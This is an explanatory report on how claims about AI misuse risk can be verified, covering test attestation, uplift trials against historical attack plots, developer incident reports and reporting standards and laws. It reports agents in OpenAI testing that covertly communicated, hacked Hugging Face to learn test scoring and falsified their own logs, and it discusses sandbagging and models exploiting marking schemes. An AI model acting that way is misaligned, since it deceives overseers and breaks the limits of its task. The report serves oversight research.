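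A developer can also run many genuine tests and publish only one. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. A company that wanted to look safe would choose the lowest score on a test of dangerous abilities. Even if all 27 versions were equally capable, the lowest score would be about two standard errors below the true value by chance. A public log would prevent this if it included every run, even those stopped early. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes its first attestation when it starts, so an abandoned test could leave a trace.

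The tested model may also be weaker than the real one. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9%. They propose having an enclave compress the model and certify that the smaller version came from the full one, but someone would still have to measure how much ability it had lost. A hash also can't show whether the weights belong to a helpful-only model, or whether the model underperformed on purpose. It can at least lock in the test's settings, such as the length of answers and the tools available, so that a reviewer can later check whether they limited the model's performance.

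Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also protect tests of very capable models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or the test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But in the process they describe, the enclave hashes software as it loads, so it wouldn't detect a later change unless something kept checking. Attestation also wouldn't catch a model that found the marking scheme in its test environment, because the model could use it without changing any software.

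Attestation can also help show whether the public gets the tested model. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' system, the developer loads the model into another enclave to serve users. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the test record and won't run the model if they differ. Each answer can then include a signed statement that links it to the model and its test result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar commercial service from Microsoft, whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions.

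This works only for the parts inside the enclave. A developer could leave the model alone and change a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the model's hash would stay the same. But even a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash. Strictly, every update would need a new test, and someone would have to decide which updates are small enough to skip.

Signed answers could be most useful in trials with people, where researchers have struggled to keep the model the same throughout. If each answer in an eight-week trial carried a signed attestation covering the model and its filters, researchers would know which day either changed, and readers could check that participants used the version reported in the paper.

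## Real attacks and recorded AI-assisted incidents

A signed record can prove which model a volunteer used, but only real attacks and failed attempts are direct evidence of what attackers do with AI. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for reliable statistics, and when someone misuses a commercial model, its developer may hold the only record of what the model contributed.

### Past plots as a yardstick

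Gupta and colleagues compared the graders' ratings of the Amazon volunteers' attack plans with past plots. They took their thresholds from a database of plots by non-state actors, counting only those with an apparent intent to release a harmful agent. This excluded vague early schemes, such as cases where the only sign of a plot was a laptop holding information about pathogens. It also excluded people who had a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten others with it.

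| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | 387 | 89 | 42 |
| Led to use of an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) | 3 (7%) |
| Caused 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon's thresholds: delivery, mass casualties | 55%, 3% | 26%, 4% | 7%, 2% |
| Ratings of AI-assisted plans: delivery, mass casualties | 11%, 11% | 7%, 2.6% | 23%, 21% |

Each rating in the last row is the lower of the technical and operational graders' averages. Gupta and colleagues compared that figure with each threshold.

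In the chemical column, the graders gave the AI-assisted plans an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, almost four times the 3% rate for real plots. This gap is weak evidence that AI makes such an attack more likely, because the graders seem to have overestimated how often a delivered weapon causes mass casualties. They also gave the plans an 11% chance of delivery, a fifth of the historical rate, which implies that nearly every successful delivery would hurt at least 100 people, whereas only about one use in 20 in the database did.

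The figures probably differ mainly because the plots had different aims. Every chemical plan in the trial aimed to cause at least 100 casualties at a large public event, while the database covers plots of any size. A fair comparison would use only the real plots that aimed at mass casualties, and this could reverse the result. If there were 50 such plots and they included all 11 of the worst attacks, the historical rate would be 22%, twice the graders' figure.

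The historical rate also depends on which plots are discovered. An attack that injures 100 people makes the news, while someone who gives up after a month may leave no trace. If the database had missed half of all chemical plots, and all of those had failed, the true rate of mass casualties would be 1.4%.

The graders' 11% average for the AI-assisted plans isn't comparable to the historical figure, so the gap between them can't measure uplift. A better comparison would be with the graders' ratings of the plans written without AI. If those plans also averaged 11%, the difference from the historical figure would come from the scenario and the graders rather than the model.

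The 55% threshold for chemical delivery is too high for mass-casualty attacks because most of the 214 uses it is based on were small attacks, which are presumably easier to carry out. A model whose plans had an even chance of delivering a mass-casualty weapon would still fall below the threshold.

No biological or radiological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based those thresholds on smaller attacks. Four of the 89 biological plots caused ten or more casualties, and one of the 42 radiological plots caused 50. The researchers call the resulting thresholds, 4% for biological plots and 2% for radiological ones, reasonable upper bounds. Finding no attacks with 100 casualties is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.3% for biological plots and up to 7% for radiological ones. Using these limits as the thresholds would not change either verdict, since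 the biological rating of 2.6% would still fall below its threshold and the radiological rating of 21% would still exceed its own.

The conclusion about nuclear material is less certain. Gupta and colleagues used a separate dataset of 23 known thefts or insider transfers of dangerous nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, which suggests a success rate of 17% for the smugglers. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 39%, a range that includes the graders' estimate of 8%. The data would also omit any theft that nobody noticed. Outsiders can't examine the 23 cases because the dataset, held at the University of Maryland, isn't public.

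Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote the study, helped create both datasets. He would be well placed to pick out the plots that resemble Amazon's scenarios and publish the rates for those alone.

### What an attack-free period can rule out

Years of widespread AI use without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack would set an upper bound on the risk, which people sometimes argue is useful. Anyone can calculate this bound. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *t*, so three years without an attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one a year.

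Now suppose that the rate without AI is one attack in 50 years and that AI doubles it to one in 25.

| Attack-free period | Highest rate still compatible, per year | Chance of no attack at one in 50 years | Chance of no attack at one in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 years | 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | 55% | 30% |
| 75 years | 0.04 | 22% | 5% |

Three years without an attack are likely whether or not AI has doubled the risk. Someone who put the probability of a doubling at 50% before those three years should still put it at about 48.5% afterwards. Ruling out a doubling would take 75 years without an attack, and even if AI had no effect, there is a 78% chance of at least one attack in that time. Detecting a real doubling by counting attacks, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 450 years.

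The bound still helps rule out extreme forecasts. If the true rate were five attacks a year, we would expect 15 in three years, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in three million. But developers are arguing about much smaller risks. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1% in his imagined scenario, and both figures are at least 100 times below the bound.

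The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which favors the argument. Most of the years without an attack would have involved models weaker than the newest one, and a plot that began with this year's model may take another year or two to surface. For a model released two months ago, the relevant attack-free period is two months. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it was somewhat reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable for harm that would happen often, but a few weeks is too short to detect a change in the rate of an event that happens once in decades.

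Attempted attacks are more informative than successful ones because there are more of them. If the police learn of ten plots a year, they should expect about 30 in three years, give or take five or six. A doubling to 60 would stand out clearly, but successful mass-casualty attacks are too rare for a doubling to be detectable. Counting attempts would also improve one of the weakest inputs to risk models. However, a rise could just mean that the police were looking harder, and it wouldn't show whether AI made each attempt more likely to succeed.

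### What AI contributed to a physical attack

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen, or released one. This finding doesn't cover a person who asks a chatbot for advice and does everything else by hand, which is the case most uplift estimates describe. Governments may also know of cases that they haven't made public.

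Criminal cases are a promising source of evidence about such people. Investigators who seize a suspect's phone and computer may be able to read the chatbot conversations alongside records of web searches, purchases and failed attempts. The defence can challenge the prosecution's account, which nobody can do with a company's summary of its own logs.

Uplift depends on what the defendant would have done without the model, which a court doesn't have to settle. Suppose 100 attackers use a chatbot and 20 succeed, but 15 of them would have succeeded with a search engine. A list of successful AI-assisted attacks would have 20 entries, although the model caused only five of the successes. To estimate that number, a reader would need to know whether each attacker had already found the same information elsewhere, whether the model's answer was correct, and whether it solved a problem that had stopped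 the attacker.

As more people use chatbots, an attacker's use of one will also become weaker evidence that it helped. If 60% of adults use chatbots, about 60% of attackers should have used one even if it never helped any of them. Some uses may even have prevented harm, but court records would probably miss them, because a plotter who followed a wrong answer and gave up is unlikely to be prosecuted.

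### Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to learn from, and developers sometimes detect them through their own services. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

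Anthropic's main claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

Anthropic's 13-page report contains little evidence. It describes the stages of the campaign and mentions thousands of requests, at a peak rate of several per second, but names no victims and includes no logs. It also leaves out "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders therefore can't tell whether they were victims too, and contrasts this with the detailed indicators that government cyber agencies publish. The attackers relied mostly on common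 open-source tools, so some traces might have looked like ordinary security testing, but Anthropic doesn't give this or any other reason for leaving out the indicators.

Two worked examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check of its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the AI's share was between 86% and 99%, but people made all of the decisions to proceed. Anthropic inferred its figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't define the unit of work, so the figure is hard to prove right or wrong. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports outside doubts about it.

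Even an accurate automation figure wouldn't measure uplift. If an operation normally takes a team 100 hours and AI cuts their work to 15, the team could attack almost seven times as many targets in the same time. But Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. If checking these claims took another 25 hours per operation, the team could attack only two and a half times as many targets.

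Anthropic says that the attackers had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with its examples of people reviewing hours of work in minutes. The examples may count only the time spent on approvals. Anthropic doesn't say how long the checking took, how often the group succeeded before it used Claude, or what the group did after losing its accounts. A sharp slowdown in the attacks would have been good evidence that the group depended on Claude, but if the group had switched to another company's model within a day, Claude would have added little to what was already available.

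BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) describes criticism that Anthropic made the report up and criticism that it overstated what had happened. Fabrication seems unlikely, because Anthropic told victims and authorities about the campaign, who could have contradicted it, and because the report is partly about Anthropic's own safeguards failing. Overstatement is more plausible. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is powerful, and it ends the report by urging defenders to adopt AI. It also suggests that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models, although it can see only how people use Claude.

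### How one account became many records

The campaign now appears in several official and public records, but this doesn't mean that several organisations have confirmed it. In its letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) attributed the facts to Anthropic's November 2025 report. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the same seven activities as Anthropic's summary, in the same order and almost the same words, so MITRE probably relied on Anthropic too.

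Details changed as others retold Anthropic's account. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic, calling the attackers "likely" linked to China. But a reader of its entry could easily conclude that the attackers had stolen data from about 30 organisations, when Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's account of the December 2025 House hearing, describes the victims as about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had said they were in multiple countries.

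The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, groups 34 reports under this incident. The number of reports is a poor measure of how well established an incident is, because it includes sceptical coverage, such as the Ars Technica and BleepingComputer articles, which are mainly about reasons for doubt.

Corroboration would have to come from someone with separate evidence of the attack, such as a victim, an intelligence agency or a security firm with its own logs. Logan Graham of Anthropic, one of the four witnesses at the House hearing, was describing his own employer's investigation, so his testimony is weaker support. Because lying to Congress is a crime, it is still some evidence that the company believed its account.

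### Outsiders read OpenAI's logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows what outsiders can establish when a developer lets them read its private logs. It doesn't measure how much AI helps a malicious person, because nobody had asked the agents to break in.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but their analysis used free access to OpenAI's models valued at about $400,000. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

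They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' actions seemed aimed more at learning how OpenAI would score their test than at stealing the answers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test. The attack is therefore good evidence of what AI can do to a real company's systems, but weaker evidence of what a member of the public could make a released model do.

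The investigation improved as OpenAI gave the researchers more data. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts. They couldn't use these to estimate what share of agents took part, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. The researchers could then estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board had taken part.

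They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 supports that conclusion only if they traced nearly all of the messages. If they traced all 100, up to 3% of the activity could still be missing, and if they traced 98, up to 6%. Other reviewers could easily repeat this check whenever a company shares a selection of its logs.

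In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified the record to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Investigators usually treat logs as neutral evidence, which is unsafe when the system under investigation can alter them.

The transcripts were also far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and described one deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it on purpose. An obvious check would be to have another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts, though OpenAI would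 have to agree to share them.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report covers a longer period than the researchers' 91-page report. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists subjects outside the scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

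OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the arrangement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

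Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms. One complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. Another replied that OpenAI had at least invited the team back twice when its initial access proved insufficient. In a separate comment, a reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

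The restrictions cast little doubt on the finding that hundreds of agents took part, since the researchers saw the messages and could trace them. But they prevented the researchers from judging whether this was an isolated event. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the team wasn't allowed to investigate that. It also couldn't look for the cause by questioning the main model or rerunning the test with different instructions, because OpenAI had shut the model down and denied access even to its own researchers.

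OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shouldn't count as a separate confirmation. OpenAI says the outsiders' work informed its analysis, and the outsiders worked from OpenAI's data. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, so that validation wasn't independent of OpenAI.

Hugging Face's evidence is more valuable because the company kept its own records and had no reason to protect OpenAI. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found the same thing in the transcripts. Two organisations' separate records therefore agree, though only on one detail. Anthropic published nothing about the 2025 campaign that would allow such a comparison.

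### Incidents that nobody reports

A developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and Fortune says OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A developer that does notice an attack may have no duty to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says European rules on reporting serious incidents apply only once a model is on the market, which the main model in this attack never was. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of AI agents misbehaving at the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

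Misuse by customers is even harder to count. A company sees only what happens on its own service, so an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately will not appear in any developer's threat report. The attackers a company catches may be the careless ones. It can often see what they asked for but not whether the attack worked, and it chooses which cases to publish.

These reports are therefore a poor guide to trends. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 group labels to an Anthropic report on misuse from September 2026 and one to the report on the espionage campaign. The two reports had different purposes, so the higher count doesn't show that misuse grew. Even a rise between two similar reports could mislead. If a company caught 10% of 300 misusers one year and 20% of 200 the next, its count would rise from 30 to 40 while the number of misusers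 fell by a third.

Such errors can affect formal estimates. Murray and colleagues used threat intelligence and past cases to set the no-AI baseline for their cyber risk models. If the records miss many ordinary attacks, the baseline will be too low. If some of the recorded attackers were already using AI undetected, the baseline will include part of the uplift.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases are missing with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose developers list 40 AI-assisted attacks, security firms list 30 from their clients' records, and six attacks appear on both lists. The developers have then found a fifth of the attacks on the security firms' list. If they also found a fifth of all attacks, the total is about 200, although the two lists together contain 64.

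The method works only if the lists are independent. Suppose the security firms had also copied ten attacks from the developers' published reports. Their list would grow to 40, with 16 attacks on both lists, and the estimated total would fall to 100 (40 × 40 ÷ 16). Copying would halve the estimate even though no one had learned anything new about the attacks. The records of the 2025 espionage campaign show how easily this could happen. Compilers could prevent it by noting who first observed each incident and what they saw for themselves.

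## Proposed standards and legal duties

A developer that publishes an uplift estimate can usually choose which details to include. Researchers, testing organisations and governments have written rules that limit this choice. Some cover what a developer's report should contain, and others govern how outside evaluators work or require companies to hire them.

The table compares six of these standards and duties by what happens to unpublished evidence. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, and the assurance levels are a scheme for grading audits. California's SB 53 is binding. The others are voluntary, although the European code helps companies comply with another binding law.

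| | What it requires | Who sees the unpublished evidence | What the public version may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Up to 28 facts about each chemical or biological benchmark | An independent party that vouches for it | Hazardous or proprietary details |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Access, independence and openness in outside tests | The evaluator | Hazardous details and intellectual property, but not bad results |
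| Assurance levels | Audits of increasing depth | The auditor | Legitimately confidential details |
| EU Code of Practice | Valid, reproducible tests and outside evaluators | The European Commission and the evaluators | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The company keeps it for five years | Trade secrets and security matters, with reasons |
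| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the committee | Potentially everything, since none of its four layers is a duty to publish |

### What STREAM requires in a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, is the most detailed of these on weapons tests. Eight researchers, including some from METR and SecureBio, published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies.

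The developer has to describe the threat first, stating which ability a test measures, what sort of attacker it concerns, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability. It should print a sample question, give the number of questions, and explain the marking. If people marked the answers, the developer should say who they were, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another AI model marked the answers, the developer should name it and compare its marks with an expert's.

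The report also has to identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and what the testers did to draw out the model's full ability. A developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how much that version differs from the released one. The report has to give the uncertainty in the scores and the number of runs. It also has to compare the scores with a baseline, preferably human experts, and state how many experts there were, how long they had and which tools they could use.

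Five more criteria concern the conclusion. The developer must explain how the tests led to the conclusion, what result would have changed it, and whether anyone recorded that in advance. The developer must also forecast how the model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and report any serious disagreement. In the standard's sample answer, an invented company reports that three of its eight core safety staff disputed the risk rating and explains how it resolved the dispute.

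A report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. Under STREAM, outsiders have enough information to scrutinise the tests only if the report fully meets every applicable criterion. The score measures openness, so a developer could get full marks by fully describing a useless test. That seems the right design, because a full description lets readers see that the test is useless. The standard also warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe, though companies may still use it that way in their marketing.

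Developers can withhold dangerous or proprietary details without losing marks if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. They can also black out parts of a sample question. One invented example hides the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps, but shows the rest of the task, roughly how long the missing passages are, and a note that the question is about average in difficulty.

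The value of the independent party's attestation depends on what it checked. The standard requires the party to vouch for the rigour of the methods used to draw out a model's ability. For other withheld details, it requires only an attestation "relevant to this information", so an institute might confirm that it received a set of questions without judging whether they were good.

### How three reports scored

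In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard they had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three reports came out before STREAM, so none of the companies was ignoring it.

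Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, the number left from the 28 if alternatives such as human and automated marking count only once. For eight of these, at least one report met the criterion in full. For another eight, the best report met it only in part. No report met the other seven. With half a point for each partly met criterion, a composite of the companies' best passages would earn 12 points out of 23, or 52%.

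The actual reports did worse. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, with a single correct answer per question, instead of the all-or-nothing marking that SecureBio recommends. When SecureBio tested both models with all-or-nothing marking, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format was probably too easy to distinguish the two models.

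Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology result but no human scores, and the other two companies did the reverse. Readers need both to tell whether a model beats the experts. Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores to Google DeepMind's chart and found Gemini ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, though, because the experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did, a difference Reed and colleagues note in a caption.

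None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Opus 4 report describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. Publishing one partly redacted question would have shown which, with little risk of misuse or of spoiling the test.

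Three reports from 2025 don't show what current practice is, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already improving. They also sent their marks to the companies for comment, which most reviewers don't do. But STREAM can't penalise developers for tests they never ran. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, but ran no tests for chemical risk. STREAM would give the company marks for testing the released version without deducting any for the missing chemical tests.

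The bigger omission is that the scoring doesn't cover trials with people. An appendix gives preliminary advice from specialists who had run such trials. Many of them thought that having participants plan an attack on paper was a highly dubious proxy for a realistic threat, a criticism that applies to Amazon's trial and most earlier ones. The appendix recommends explaining how the researchers chose the task and otherwise following CONSORT, medicine's guidelines for reporting randomised trials.

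### Rules for outside evaluators

A complete report is of limited use if the evaluator had too little access to the model, a problem the AEF-1 standard addresses. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it complies. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned release, and another without safety filters or safety training. Its public reports list the versions it received and disclose whether limited access prevented it from judging anything. It takes payment for some assessments, discloses which, and never lets payment depend on the result. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing.

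The developer reads the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. SecureBio may remove that information and any biological details that would be dangerous to publish, and it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. The developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. These terms are much stricter than those METR accepted in its pilot with several companies, where a participant could withdraw without anyone outside knowing.

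Some findings will fall under both rules. For example, a company's safeguard failure rate is unfavourable, and the company may sincerely regard it as a commercial secret. AEF-1 should favour publication in that case, but it was adopted by evaluators rather than developers, and a company that dislikes the outcome can decline the next assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights in the contract, so that a developer can't restrict access once evaluators have found something worrying. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, is less definite. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when that is.

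SecureBio adds its own rules to protect its tests. To check for leaks, it regularly compares models' scores on a held-out set of questions, which it shares with nobody, with their scores on the rest. It also gives developers only overall scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular questions. But this also keeps developers from spotting badly marked questions, which they are well placed to do because they know their models' answers best.

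### Government guidance and graded audits

NIST's two main drafts on the subject create no legal duties. The second draft of AI 800-1, from January 2025, covers how developers should manage the risk of misuse, from anticipating threats before training to collecting reports of misuse after release. The first draft of AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers how to choose an automated benchmark that fits the question, run it, and report the result with its uncertainty.

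On validity, STREAM cites the American institute that wrote AI 800-1 as favouring test formats that resemble real misuse over multiple choice. AI 800-2 applies the same concern to the choice of benchmark, because a precise score doesn't make an unsuitable test suitable. But it covers only automated tests, so it doesn't explain how to check whether a model with a high score would help a person.

NIST has also been preparing a general standard for testing and validating AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, and pointed to its own technical reports as a record of current practice. AI companies have most of the experience, but a standard that copies their practice will not reveal the flaws in it.

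Other governments' testers have focused on what to disclose. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which risk a test covers and which kind of user it represents, such as an ordinary customer or a skilled attacker. The UK AI Security Institute says the Canadian piece argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold weapons data and working methods for defeating safeguards. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued best practices for automated testing in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. Both institutes belong to the network, along with the United States, the European Union and six other members.

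Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and founded AVERI, has proposed the main scheme for grading audits, with colleagues from 27 other institutions. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited examination of a company's systems to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Signed attestations from secure hardware could help at the highest level. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* lists the scheme's principles for designing an audit, which include independence, rigour and access to information.

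Readers could use the levels to judge how thoroughly an auditor had been able to check, whereas "independently audited" can currently mean anything from a week with a draft report to a year with the live systems. Even the highest level wouldn't show that the developer's estimate is right, because an honestly run test can still have poor construct validity. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge companies against relevant standards, but uplift trials have no settled standard.

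### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", including help with weapons. A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

The code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects what it was meant to test and not a flaw in how it was run. A result is reproducible if other people could get a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions. Few published uplift trials could meet the reproducibility requirement, because researchers often lose access to the model version they tested.

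Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent evaluators unless their model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal for nuclear and biological tests, because few specialists have both the expertise and the permission to do them.

Most of this evidence goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Signatories publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would undermine their safeguards. An American company would have to withhold results that the NNSA had classified, even from the Commission.

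Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

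The power to rerun a test matters more for checking estimates than the fines do. None of the American measures below gives a regulator a comparable power over a company that refuses to cooperate. But the Commission will need people who can judge a biological or nuclear test, and it will compete for them with the developers and the national institutes.

### Laws that rely on a company's own promises

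American duties come mostly from the states. The dates below matter because several of the laws have yet to take effect.

| Measure | Stage | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
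| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Verification organisations need a state designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months |

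Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

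Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason. Companies have since rewritten several of these frameworks, so the scores are dated, but vague commitments are still hard to enforce because a court can hardly find that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". If companies can be fined for breaking their commitments, their lawyers also have a reason to remove anything specific.

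SB 53 is better on redaction. A company that removes information from a published document has to say what kind it was and why it was removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later check whether a result withheld as a trade secret was actually withheld because it was embarrassing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

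*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) surveys the newer laws on outside verification. Of the four state laws it lists as enacted, only Illinois's requires developers to submit to an audit. California's SB 813 lets an organisation earn a designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five such organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission whether the idea is feasible.

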